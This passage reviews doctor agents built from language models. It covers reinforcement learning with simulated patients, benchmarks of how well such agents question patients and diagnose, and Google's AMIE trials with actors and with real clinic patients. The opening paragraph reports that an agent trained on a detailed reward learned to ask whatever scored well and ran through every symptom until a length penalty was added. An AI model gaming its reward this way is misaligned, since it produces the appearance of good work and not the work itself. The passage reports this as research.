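A detailed reward can cause the opposite problem, an agent that asks whatever scores well. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented scenarios. Another Gemini model scored each consultation on 26 scales covering diagnosis, treatment plan, history, communication, notes and style. Without a penalty for length, the agent worked through every possible symptom instead of following a hypothesis, so the researchers deducted points from the 30th turn onwards. The median consultation still grew from about 18 to 23 turns.

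### Habits learned from one simulator

A doctor agent that practises with only one patient agent may learn that agent's habits. DoctorAgent-RL's patient agent uses the same model that the doctor agent started from, and it fills gaps in its profile with symptoms inferred from the diagnosis. Questions about textbook symptoms therefore tend to succeed, as they do with DDO's patient agent, and the doctor agent gets little practice with unusual cases. It also gets little practice with patients who change the subject, as the real patients in Lu and colleagues' study often did.

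More varied patients should reduce this risk. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) uses anonymised real cases, balanced by specialty, how common the disease is, age, sex and other illnesses. Liévin and colleagues give each patient a personality, a level of medical knowledge and a willingness to talk, and some patients mislead the doctor. In one scenario, a polite but terse woman has swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill", but names it only if the doctor agent asks which one. The agent asked, learned that she had started lisinopril two weeks earlier, and correctly identified the drug as the cause. But the patient agent is also Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the variety is limited to the ways one model simulates how patients talk.

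The best check is a simulator that the agent has never met. *TrustMed-RL* includes three such tests.

| Test cases | Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind as in training | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| AgentClinic, exam questions | 53.6% | 62.2% |
| AgentClinic, journal cases | 21.4% | 26.2% |
| MTMedDialog | 40.7% | 48.7% |

The agent gained about 21 points in the environment it was trained in but only five to nine elsewhere. Some of what it learned carries over, but the rest seems specific to that environment's cases, menus and scoring. The larger HealthGPT-Pro-27B, without this training, did better than the trained agent on both AgentClinic sets.

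Liévin and colleagues likewise regard outside tests as their main evidence, since their own test cases share a generator and a scoring scheme with the training cases. In a benchmark of patients who return for three visits, the agent's communication score rose with training from 83.7% to 92.2%, and its treatment reasoning score from 80.1% to 88.4%. The combined score for diagnosis and management rose only from 90.4% to 90.7%. Here too, another Gemini model did the grading, but clinicians also compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which agent was which, and they preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of them.

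DoctorAgent-RL is the only one of these systems whose developers report a test with real patients. Twenty people aged from their 20s to their 80s consulted it online about their own illnesses, and its diagnosis matched the reference exactly in 14 cases. Feng and colleagues take this as proof that the agent works outside the simulation, but with so few patients the true rate of exact matches could plausibly lie between about 46% and 88%. Also, no doctor or untrained model questioned the same people for comparison.

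### Learning without changing the weights

A doctor agent can also improve if the system stores past cases and adds the most similar ones to the model's instructions when a new patient arrives. This doesn't change the model's weights, so it works with models that only their owners can retrain. A person can also read or delete any stored case.

Li, Lai and colleagues built an early example, Agent Hospital, in 2024. Its doctor agents worked in a simulated hospital and learned from their mistakes as they saw more patients. But Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal (2025) point out in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Simulations for Realistic Clinical Interactions* that the agents received a complete report on each patient, so they never had to gather the findings.

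In MedAgentSim, a system by Almansoori and colleagues, the doctor agent has to gather the findings itself. When the agent is ready to diagnose, the system retrieves similar cases from two stores, one of whole consultations that ended in a correct diagnosis and one of lessons from mistakes. Several doctor agents study the new case alongside the retrieved material and vote on the diagnosis. After a wrong diagnosis, the doctor agent reflects on the error and tries again, and the system keeps the lesson only if the second attempt succeeds.

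| Cases | Llama 3.3 70B, basic agents | Llama 3.3 70B, MedAgentSim | GPT-4o, basic agents | GPT-4o, MedAgentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 exam cases | 54.7% | 70.8% | 52.8% | 66.0% |
| 288 hospital cases | 36.8% | 79.5% | 34.4% | 75.3% |
| 120 journal cases with images | 24.2% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.5% |

Memory accounts for only part of these gains. Almansoori and colleagues added the components to Llama one at a time and tested each version on the exam cases. The examiner agent raised the score by 4.7 points, memory by 5.7 (six cases), step-by-step reasoning by 3.8 and voting by 1.9.

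The paper doesn't give a similar breakdown for the hospital cases, where accuracy more than doubled. It also doesn't describe a separate set of patients for filling the stores, so the agent seems to fill them from the test cases as it works. If the same diseases recur often among the hospital patients, an early case could supply the answer to a later one. That would be useful in a real hospital, but the score would then depend heavily on how similar the patients are.

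MedAgentSim retrieves old cases only after the questioning has finished, so its memory can improve the diagnosis but not the questions. EvoPatient's doctor agents come closer to learning how to ask, because they store sequences of questions that worked well. MedAgentSim also needs feedback after each patient on whether the diagnosis was right. A simulation provides this immediately, but in a clinic it may take weeks, and it may never arrive if the patient doesn't come back.

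## The effect of extra information on accuracy

Rewarding a doctor agent for gathering findings makes sense only if the findings improve its diagnoses, which they don't always do. The trained agent in *TrustMed-RL* obtained more of the test findings than GPT-5, but GPT-5 was right far more often.

### Asking, obtaining and using

A doctor agent can fail by asking too few questions. It can also ask many questions but learn little that matters, because the questions are irrelevant or the patient can't answer them. Even when it obtains the right facts, it can use them badly.

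*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a 55-year-old man in intensive care who suddenly developed blisters on his chest and arms. The doctor agent asked how long he had had the rash, whether he had been in contact with anything new and whether he had started any new medicines. These sensible questions didn't bring out two useful facts in his file, that he had had fevers and that he lay tightly wrapped in blankets. He had miliaria crystallina, tiny blisters that form when sweat can't escape from the skin. The agent still reached the right diagnosis, but a model that had never learned that trapped sweat can cause blisters would probably have missed it even with both facts.

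*ClinDEF* reports how much models asked, measured by the number of turns, how much they found out, measured by the positive findings (symptoms and abnormal results) they uncovered, and how accurately they diagnosed. Fifteen models each diagnosed five sets of 300 invented patients, with a limit of 15 turns and with GPT-5 playing both the patient and the examiner. Five other language models scored each medical history for completeness. The table shows four of the 15 models.

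| Doctor agent | Turns | Positive findings | Completeness of history (out of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 48.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B took the most complete history of all 15 models but had the lowest accuracy. It uncovered about as many positive findings as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the 25-point difference in their accuracy probably comes from how well they used the findings. GPT-4.1-mini uncovered 50% more findings than Gemini but was no more accurate.

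Across all 15 models, accuracy rose with the number of turns (correlation about 0.59) and the number of positive findings (about 0.51), but had almost no relation to the completeness of the history (about −0.11). One reason may be that the history score includes coverage of allergies, family history and social circumstances whether or not they are relevant to the illness. Findings are also easier to obtain from the patient agent than from a real patient, because the agent has a description of the disease and makes up a fitting answer when the description doesn't cover the question.

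### Longer consultations

The most direct way to study the effect of extra information is to let the same doctor agent ask more questions. Schmidgall and colleagues did this in AgentClinic by running GPT-4 as the doctor agent with five different turn limits.

| Turn limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25% |
| 15 | 38% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 25 | 48% |
| 30 | 43% |

The rise in accuracy up to 20 turns is too large to be chance, but better information explains only part of it. With a low limit, the agent sometimes ran out of turns without giving a diagnosis, which counts as a failure. Making it give its best guess on the last turn would have shown how much the missing information alone lowered accuracy.

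The drop in accuracy after 20 turns is less certain. Nine points on 215 cases is about 19 patients, which is close to what chance could produce. Schmidgall and colleagues suspect that the growing text became hard for the model to process. The simulation may also contribute, because a doctor agent with extra turns orders more tests that aren't in the case file. The examiner agent reports those tests as normal by default, which can mislead the doctor agent.

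Newer models have overtaken the accuracy figures. For example, MedKGI reached 69.8% on cases adapted from AgentClinic using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It is less clear whether accuracy still falls after 20 turns. *Medmarks* runs newer models on AgentClinic, but with the default limit of 20 turns, so its scores don't show what happens beyond that. Current models handle much longer texts than GPT-4 did, so the fall is probably the part of the result least likely to hold. In the simulation by Nori and colleagues, panels running on o3 and GPT-5 were slightly more accurate when they could spend more on tests.

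### The same case as a text and as a conversation

Johri and colleagues built the CRAFT-MD framework to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to gather the facts through conversation. Of its 2,000 cases, 1,800 came from US licensing exam questions. The other 200 were skin cases, half of them newly written so that no model could have seen them. Each model diagnosed the cases in four ways, both with four answer options and with none.

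| What the model received | GPT-4, options | GPT-4, no options | GPT-3.5, options | GPT-3.5, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's first message | 52.0% | 13.3% | 43.5% | 12.3% |
| Its own conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% | 46.7% | 16.9% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% | 50.7% | 17.4% |
| The written case | 82.0% | 48.6% | 65.7% | 37.5% |

Without answer options, GPT-4 was right twice as often after a conversation in which it asked questions as after the first message alone, but it was still far less accurate than when given the written case.

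The summary contains only what the patient agent revealed, rewritten as one paragraph, so any gain from it must come from using the same facts better. The remaining gap between the summary and the written case is mostly due to facts the model never obtained. With answer options, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower in the conversation than on the written case, and the summary recovered 4.2 of those points, leaving 15.1. Without options, the summary recovered only 0.8 of 22.2 points. GPT-4's main problem was therefore obtaining the facts. The small open model Mistral 7B had more trouble with the conversational form, and with options the summary recovered 8.7 of the 21.1 points that Mistral had lost.

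This split is only approximate. The written case's author knew the answer, so part of its advantage may come from the wording rather than the facts. According to the dermatologists who reviewed the skin cases, some exam cases fitted several diseases without the answer options, which lowers every score in the columns without options.

The dermatologists also read 45 conversations by each model. GPT-4 took a complete history in 71% of them, LLaMA 2 in 51%, GPT-3.5 in 31% and Mistral in 9%. LLaMA 2 thus collected more information than GPT-3.5, but it was less accurate in all four conditions. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the same framework to neurosurgery board questions, and accuracy again fell when a conversation replaced the written case.

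All four of these models are old, but an accuracy gap between conversations and full cases still appears with later ones. Sanghvi and colleagues' MeDxAgent, running on GPT-4o, closed only about half of it.

### When a task arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), a study outside medicine, isolates the accuracy lost to the conversation itself. A simulated user reveals each of 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, a piece at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

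Across 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores were on average 39% lower when the task arrived in pieces over several turns than when it arrived all at once. When the models received the same pieces together in one list, they kept 95.1% of their performance on the whole task. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the information over several turns, rather than from missing information.

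The models lost more in reliability than in ability. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. The best runs were only 16% worse than when the models had the whole task at the start, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Models tended to propose a full answer too early, guess the missing details and keep those guesses after the real details arrived. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the whole task at the start.

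Laban and colleagues' experiment probably overstates the loss of accuracy in a consultation, because they didn't warn the models that more information was coming, whereas a doctor agent's instructions tell it to ask questions first. The small gains from CRAFT-MD's summaries also suggest that the loss is smaller.

Part of this result doesn't seem to hold for newer models. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, they lost little accuracy on cases split into pieces if the diagnostic question came last, so they can put a case together from fragments. They still answered too early when the question came first.

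### Missed questions and faulty reasoning

A *viva voce* is an oral examination in which a medical student asks for findings and the examiner supplies them. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces VivaBench, a benchmark that applies this format to about a thousand published case reports. The doctor agent first takes a history, examines the patient and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders tests and gives a final diagnosis, but can't go back to ask more questions.

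| Model | Questions and examinations | Test orders | Correct before tests | Correct after tests | Correct with the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 2.3 | 17% | 35% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 2.9 | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 12% | 23% | 61% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 3.4 | 1.6 | 10% | 16% | 60% |

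Tests roughly doubled the accuracy of most models, but even the best model got only about half as many cases right as it did with the whole case file. Grok 3 Mini had one of the larger gaps, scoring 60% with the whole file and 16% in the examination. It could evidently recognise many of these diseases, but it didn't obtain or use enough information to do so in the examination.

Chiu and colleagues compared what each model requested with the findings relevant to the diagnosis. Most models' requests were fairly relevant but missed many of these findings, so their precision (the share of requests that were relevant) was higher than their recall (the share of relevant findings requested). The models chose tests less well than questions, and sometimes ordered very specialised tests, such as genetic ones, with little reason.

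A language model then attributed 348 of 738 failures to unsuitable hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate tests and nine to errors in disease coding. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is a bigger problem than their medical knowledge. The high scores on complete cases support this, but the categories overlap, since a model may choose an unsuitable hypothesis because it lacks the knowledge that a rare disease can look like a common one.

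The whole-case scores may also be too high because the models, which were current in 2025, could have seen these published reports in training, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge. Sanghvi and colleagues later scored 43.3% under VivaBench's set-up using GPT-4o and a team of agents, better than any model in the table, so careful design can recover some of the lost accuracy.

*AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested newer models on 437 intensive-care patients. An AI evaluator scored 12 models on eight scales of up to 5 points each, deducting points for specified faults. The table compares two of these scales for three generations of OpenAI's models and for the model that covered the most information.

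| Model | Information coverage | Diagnosis and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| GPT-5 | 2.89 | 3.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.48 | 3.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.02 | 2.63 |

Each new OpenAI model diagnosed better, but GPT-5.5 covered less information than GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 left out the patient's past medical history in 92.8% of consultations, and HuatuoGPT-o1, which left it out least often, still did so in 61.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 covered the most information but tied for the lowest diagnosis score. Newer models have therefore become better at using information but not consistently better at obtaining it, although DeepSeek's coverage rose from 2.08 with V3 to 2.98 with V4-Pro.

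Nearly every model also failed to follow up on the patient's uncertain answers in more than 90% of consultations. *ClinDEF* found that the models it tested usually ended the consultation with a definite diagnosis based on incomplete evidence, and none scored above 4 out of 10 for acknowledging doubt.

Within single consultations, the eight scales in *AIPatient Arena* were almost unrelated, with every correlation below 0.13. The paper takes this as evidence that each scale measures something different, but noisy marking would also weaken the correlations. Five medical experts reviewed 120 consultations and were generally satisfied with the AI's marks, but having them mark the consultations themselves without seeing the AI's marks would have been a stronger test of the marking.

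### Reading charts without asking

In April 2026, Science published a study that tested how well a model uses information that other people have gathered. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers gave a preview version of OpenAI's o1 and two doctors the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the doctors had only what the records contained at each of three stages. The first was triage and the last, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), was admission to the hospital. At triage, the model was right in about 67% of cases and the doctors in 50% to 55%.

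The doctors gained more from the later findings than the model did, which narrowed the gap between them. This may be because decisive test results lead almost anyone to the same diagnosis. The study had 76 patients, and the model's lead over the better doctor at triage was about nine cases, so the exact size of that lead is uncertain.

o1's lead over the doctors was largest when it had the least information, so models probably don't do badly in simulated consultations simply because they can't reason from incomplete information. But o1 asked no questions, and a triage nurse had already decided what to ask, measure and record. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether o1 could have collected those facts itself. It also put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they would normally have seen the patients.

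### Why more information may not help

Many extra questions bring no useful answer. The patient agent in MeDxBench often had no answer, and *AIPatient Arena* found that models often repeated questions. This explains why accuracy levels off as consultations get longer, but not why it would fall.

Questions that seek to confirm a diagnosis can do harm. In VivaBench, models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept after the tests, whether or not these were correct. Removing wrong diseases from the list of possible diagnoses was more consistently associated with better accuracy than adding new ones. After the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's five final suggestions included the correct disease in 48% of cases, compared with 86% when it had the whole file. When the correct disease is missing from the list, tests chosen to distinguish between the listed diseases are unlikely to find it.

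Some measures of efficiency may encourage this habit. *ClinDEF* favours models with a high share of positive findings. However, a question certain to get a yes provides no new information, and a no can rule out a dangerous disease. DeepSeek-R1 had nearly as high a share of positive findings as Gemini 2.5 Pro (68% against 70%), but its accuracy was more than nine points lower.

Conversation length alone explains less of the loss in accuracy than it might seem to. Laban and colleagues split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became unreliable with just two pieces, and adding more made little difference. The models seem to lose accuracy because they commit to an answer before they have all the facts, which can happen as easily in a short consultation as in a long one.

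Finally, some errors would remain however well the agent asked. If a model is right in a share a of consultations and a share c of complete cases, its errors divide into two parts:

1 − a = (c − a) + (1 − c)

Some of a model's errors disappear when it is given all the case information, and better questioning or better use of the answers could in principle remove these. The rest remain even with full information. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% of VivaBench cases wrong, with 34 points from the first kind of error and 31 from the second. For LLaMA 2 in CRAFT-MD, without answer options, the split was about 10 and 83 points, so better questions could have helped it very little. GPT-3.5 was similar on the MediQ exam cases, where having all the facts raised its accuracy by only about 10 points over having just the opening information.

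The second part includes errors from a lack of knowledge, but also cases with no single right answer and correct diagnoses that the judge rejected. The formula also assumes that a model does best with the complete case, which isn't always true, because a long file can contain distracting detail that a good questioner would never ask about. Still, a developer can use the formula to decide where to start. If the first part is larger, the developer can start with the questions, the timing of the diagnosis and the record of the conversation. Otherwise, a stronger model or access to medical references is likely to help more.

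## Consultations with human patients

Better questions help only if real patients answer them much as simulated patients do, and few developers have checked this. Google has gone furthest, with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). Its researchers trained AMIE on simulated consultations, compared it with physicians in consultations with actors, and then let it question patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments. They rebuilt the system for each study, so results from one version may not hold for the next.

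### How AMIE learned to question patients

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained the first version of their model partly on exam questions and about 89,000 transcripts of real American consultations. The transcripts covered too few diseases and were full of slang, interruptions and unclear references, so the researchers also had the model generate consultations to train on.

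For each disease, the model searched the web and wrote a patient's case, including the diagnosis. Copies of the model then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator. Another copy acted as a critic, and the doctor agent used its feedback to improve the conversation. The researchers threw out consultations in which the doctor agent missed the diagnosis and trained the model on the rest. The retrained model then generated the next round of consultations. Each round yielded 11,686 consultations about 5,230 diseases.

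AMIE learned by imitating its own successful consultations. This method has the same weakness as other training with a single simulator, because one model wrote the cases, played the patients and criticised the doctor. When Tu and colleagues varied the patient agent's behaviour, AMIE coped with many personalities but was less accurate with patients who had little English.

### AMIE and physicians with the same actors

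Tu and colleagues then replaced the patient agent with trained actors. They compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 cases from Canada, Britain and India. For each case, an actor consulted AMIE and a physician by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician each gave a ranked list of diagnoses, and three specialists judged both lists.

AMIE's list was more likely than the physicians' to include the correct diagnosis, whether the specialists counted only the first entry or as many as ten. The physicians named only about five diseases on average, which put them at a disadvantage when more entries were counted. But AMIE also led when only the first three were counted, and every physician named at least three.

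To find out where AMIE's advantage came from, Tu and colleagues had it diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It was about as accurate as it had been with its own consultations, and more accurate than the physicians who had held the conversations. AMIE therefore seems to have obtained about as much useful information as the physicians and interpreted it better. When the researchers cut the conversations short at various points, they found that ten turns of either kind of consultation were enough for AMIE to produce an accurate list of possible diagnoses, and that neither AMIE nor the physicians gathered the facts faster. A language model graded both experiments, but its grades followed the same pattern as the specialists' in the main comparison.

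Physicians would probably be harder for AMIE to match at questioning in a clinic than they were in this study. Physicians rarely take a history by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. They might have learned more by telephone or face to face. The chat format may also have affected the ratings for communication. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 scales and the actors on 25 of 26, but AMIE wrote longer replies, which can look like greater care.

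Only ten of the 159 cases involved patients with no new disease of concern. AMIE did well on them, but ten cases are too few to show how often it would alarm a healthy person, which matters because much of primary care consists of ruling out disease.

### Two agents over three visits

A patient with a diagnosis still needs tests, treatment and follow-up. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a later Google model, and split the work between two agents by how quickly each part had to be done.

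The dialogue agent talks to the patient, planning, drafting and revising each reply within a few seconds. It also keeps a record across visits, with a patient summary, the differential diagnosis and the current plan.

The management agent writes the plan. It searches a library of clinical guidelines and, to save time, drafts four plans while the search runs. It then reads hundreds of pages of the guidelines it found and merges the drafts into one plan, with references. A full run takes about 80 seconds, too long for a patient to wait between messages, so the dialogue agent works from the latest finished plan.

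The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes a plan for an invented patient with headaches, whose undiagnosed illness is a pheochromocytoma, a tumour that releases hormones similar to adrenaline. The plan starts with questions about the headaches and a blood pressure reading in both arms. It then orders blood and urine tests for traces of the hormones, and recommends a scan only if those tests point to the tumour. The researchers note that the plan doesn't mention genetic testing or explicitly address whether the patient's blood pressure is already dangerously high. The second omission seems more serious, because the next appointment is one to two weeks away.

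Liévin and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each with three visits. Actors again played the patients and communicated by text. The table shows the share of plans that specialists rated favourably, with AMIE's figure first and the physicians' second.

| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan appropriate | 95% / 72% | 96% / 80% | 98% / 81% |
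| Treatments appropriate | 87% / 66% | 90% / 62% | 94% / 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% / 62% | 95% / 65% | 95% / 67% |
| Tests precise enough | 98% / 87% | 99% / 82% | 98% / 82% |

The physicians did not significantly outscore AMIE on any of the 15 scales. They were slightly better at avoiding unnecessary tests on the third visit (90% against 88%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

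AMIE and the physicians differed most in the precision of their treatments, with AMIE tending to name the drug, the dose and how long to take it. The study's format may explain part of this gap, because the physicians typed their plans as free text, whereas hospital ordering software often fills in standard doses.

The cases also favoured AMIE. The researchers built them around British guidelines, and some of the scales measured how well a plan followed guidelines, but the physicians worked in Canada and India. The physicians could read the guidelines for as long as they liked after each consultation, but AMIE could search the whole library and cite it within a minute or two.

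It is less certain that AMIE needs its elaborate design. In simulations graded by a language model, the agents' structure clearly improved history-taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash but made little or no difference with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving guidelines to the management agent did improve its plans. The grades are a rough guide, because in a preliminary test the grading model preferred AMIE's plans to the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time. The researchers attribute some of this to such graders' known bias towards machine-written text.

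### Patients at a Boston clinic

The version of AMIE that met real patients ran on Gemini 2.5 with no additional medical training. It followed detailed instructions through five phases: opening the conversation, taking a history, checking its hypotheses, giving an assessment and closing. The clinic results therefore provide no evidence on whether the training on simulated consultations was worthwhile.

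*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) reports a study that ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO. The Lancet published the paper in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

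Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE from home up to five days beforehand. AMIE questioned them and then gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, could interrupt it, and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. Another version of AMIE gives its assessment only to a supervising physician.

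The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. Of the patients invited, 140 agreed by telephone, 114 started a chat, 100 finished one and 98 also kept their appointment. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so AMIE did not have to recognise them.

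The physicians could stop a chat for four reasons: immediate concern that someone would come to harm, serious distress caused by the chat, a risk of clinical harm, or a request from the patient. They stopped none of the 100 chats, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would have meant more than 40 stops if all 1,452 visits had included a chat.

The physicians corrected or added to some of the chats. Brodeur and colleagues' preprint mentions three. In one, the physician asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had given a future date for a past operation. Reports on the published version give higher counts. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one chat, and clinical information was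 added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at up to six.

One clinician rated a chat as somewhat harmful because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. A patient agent can't become anxious, so simulations don't show this harm from a long differential diagnosis.

### Diagnoses and plans in the clinic

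Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first for 55 of the 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 75%, and in its top seven for 90%. These figures include diagnoses that were very close but not exact. With so few patients, the true rate for the first suggestion could plausibly be between about 46% and 66%.

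The reference diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 patients, no test confirmed it, so it rested on clinical judgment. Many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the appointment, and in 57% of the 44 visits where they reported doing so, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. If AMIE's list influenced a clinician's diagnosis, comparing the two would favour AMIE. AMIE was somewhat less accurate for the 46 patients with a confirming test. This bias would produce such a difference, but illnesses that need a test may also be harder to diagnose.

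Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without telling them which were AMIE's. The physicians' ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Patients and clinicians never saw AMIE's plans.

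The absence of a significant difference in 98 patients doesn't prove that AMIE and the clinicians were equally good. The disguise was also imperfect. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters guessed the source in 84% of cases and were correct in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of the guesses were right, well above the 50% expected by chance. They nevertheless take these figures as a sign that the disguise worked.

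AMIE had clearly outperformed physicians in the study with actors, but it lost this lead in the clinic. The clinicians could now speak to the patient, perform an examination, and consult the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this lack of information led AMIE to consider more diseases and therefore propose less economical tests. The study can't separate the effect of the clinicians' extra information from that of their return to a familiar way of working.

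After each turn, AMIE's internal notes included a differential diagnosis with probabilities, which a language model graded against the final diagnosis. When AMIE ended with the right diagnosis, its list was usually good from the first turn and improved with further questions, but when it ended with a wrong one, further questions didn't help. This is what one would expect if AMIE had anchored on its early ideas. Its confidence rose in both kinds of conversation, and neither confidence nor entropy predicted whether it was right. Stopping the consultation once confidence passed a threshold would therefore have been little use with these patients.

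### How patients differed from actors

Patient actors work from fixed cases, each with one complaint and a definite answer. These cases leave out two situations that arose with real patients. Of the 114 people who started a chat, two wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, and the study had to exclude them. One raised a matter related to pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. Another patient finished the chat but missed the appointment because the symptoms had gone away.

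Typing was also harder for some patients than it is for a patient agent. The supervising physicians said that older people often needed long chats, partly because they typed slowly and had long histories and many medicines. Several patients needed help with the set-up. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, so the study probably understates these difficulties.

Patients trusted AMIE less than actors had. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors playing a part have none of their own private information at stake, so their ratings are a poor guide to patients' trust. Patients also rated AMIE lower for empathy and for handling their concerns than did physicians who read the same conversations. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that patients' lower ratings may show a basic limit of studies with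 actors.

Some results were better than simulations would suggest. Physicians found the past medical history inadequate in only two of the 98 conversations, whereas the models in *AIPatient Arena* omitted it from most of their conversations. AMIE's history-taking instructions may explain part of the difference, but the physicians may also have been more lenient than an automated marking scheme, since they accepted the absence of a family history in almost half the conversations.

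Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still more positive after the appointment. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in interviews they said that patients arrived better prepared. These findings are the main evidence for the claim in the title of Schaekermann's announcement that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians. The evidence is weak because no comparison group had an ordinary appointment without a chat, and only ten clinicians and 20 patients gave interviews. All the patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them more trusting and cooperative.

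Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without this supervision. Brodeur and colleagues call for larger comparative studies. Google has also extended AMIE from text to live video consultations, but so far only in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

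### When the patient leads

In the clinic, AMIE decided what to ask, whereas people who use an ordinary chatbot usually lead the conversation themselves. In a 2026 University of Oxford study in Nature Medicine, members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. On their own, the models did well on the scenarios, but people who used them did no better than people without them.

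Since the models could handle the scenarios, the weakness must lie largely in the exchange between person and model. People may leave out facts a doctor would need because they don't know which ones matter. They may also fail to recognise the right answer when the chatbot gives it, particularly if it offers several possibilities. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, also blames the conversation and wants the public to learn how to use these tools.

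A doctor agent that leads the questioning should help with the first problem, because the patient doesn't have to know that a past operation or a new medicine is relevant if the agent asks about it. AMIE also summarised what it had understood and invited corrections before giving an assessment.

Good questioning helps much less with the second problem. For 33 of the 98 clinic patients, AMIE listed the correct diagnosis but did not rank it first. These patients could talk to a physician straight after the chat and had an appointment within days. Someone using the same system alone at home would have to decide which of up to seven diseases to take seriously. The Oxford result gives little reason to expect people to choose well.

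## Safety failures and medical supervision

A doctor agent can name the right disease and still harm someone who uses it alone at home, for example by not telling them to go to hospital that night. An accuracy score doesn't capture this harm, and it counts a missed heart attack the same as a missed cold. A consultation can be unsafe in at least five ways, and researchers could measure each one.

| Failure | Possible measure |
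|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Share of patients needing urgent care whom the agent doesn't send to it |
| Harmful advice | Share of consultations with dangerous advice, or without advice the patient needs |
| Unneeded or risky tests | Number of tests that couldn't have changed the decision, and false alarms among healthy people |
| Delay | Time from the first complaint to the right treatment |
| Unequal performance | Gap between groups of patients on any of the other measures |

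### Which failures the simulations measure

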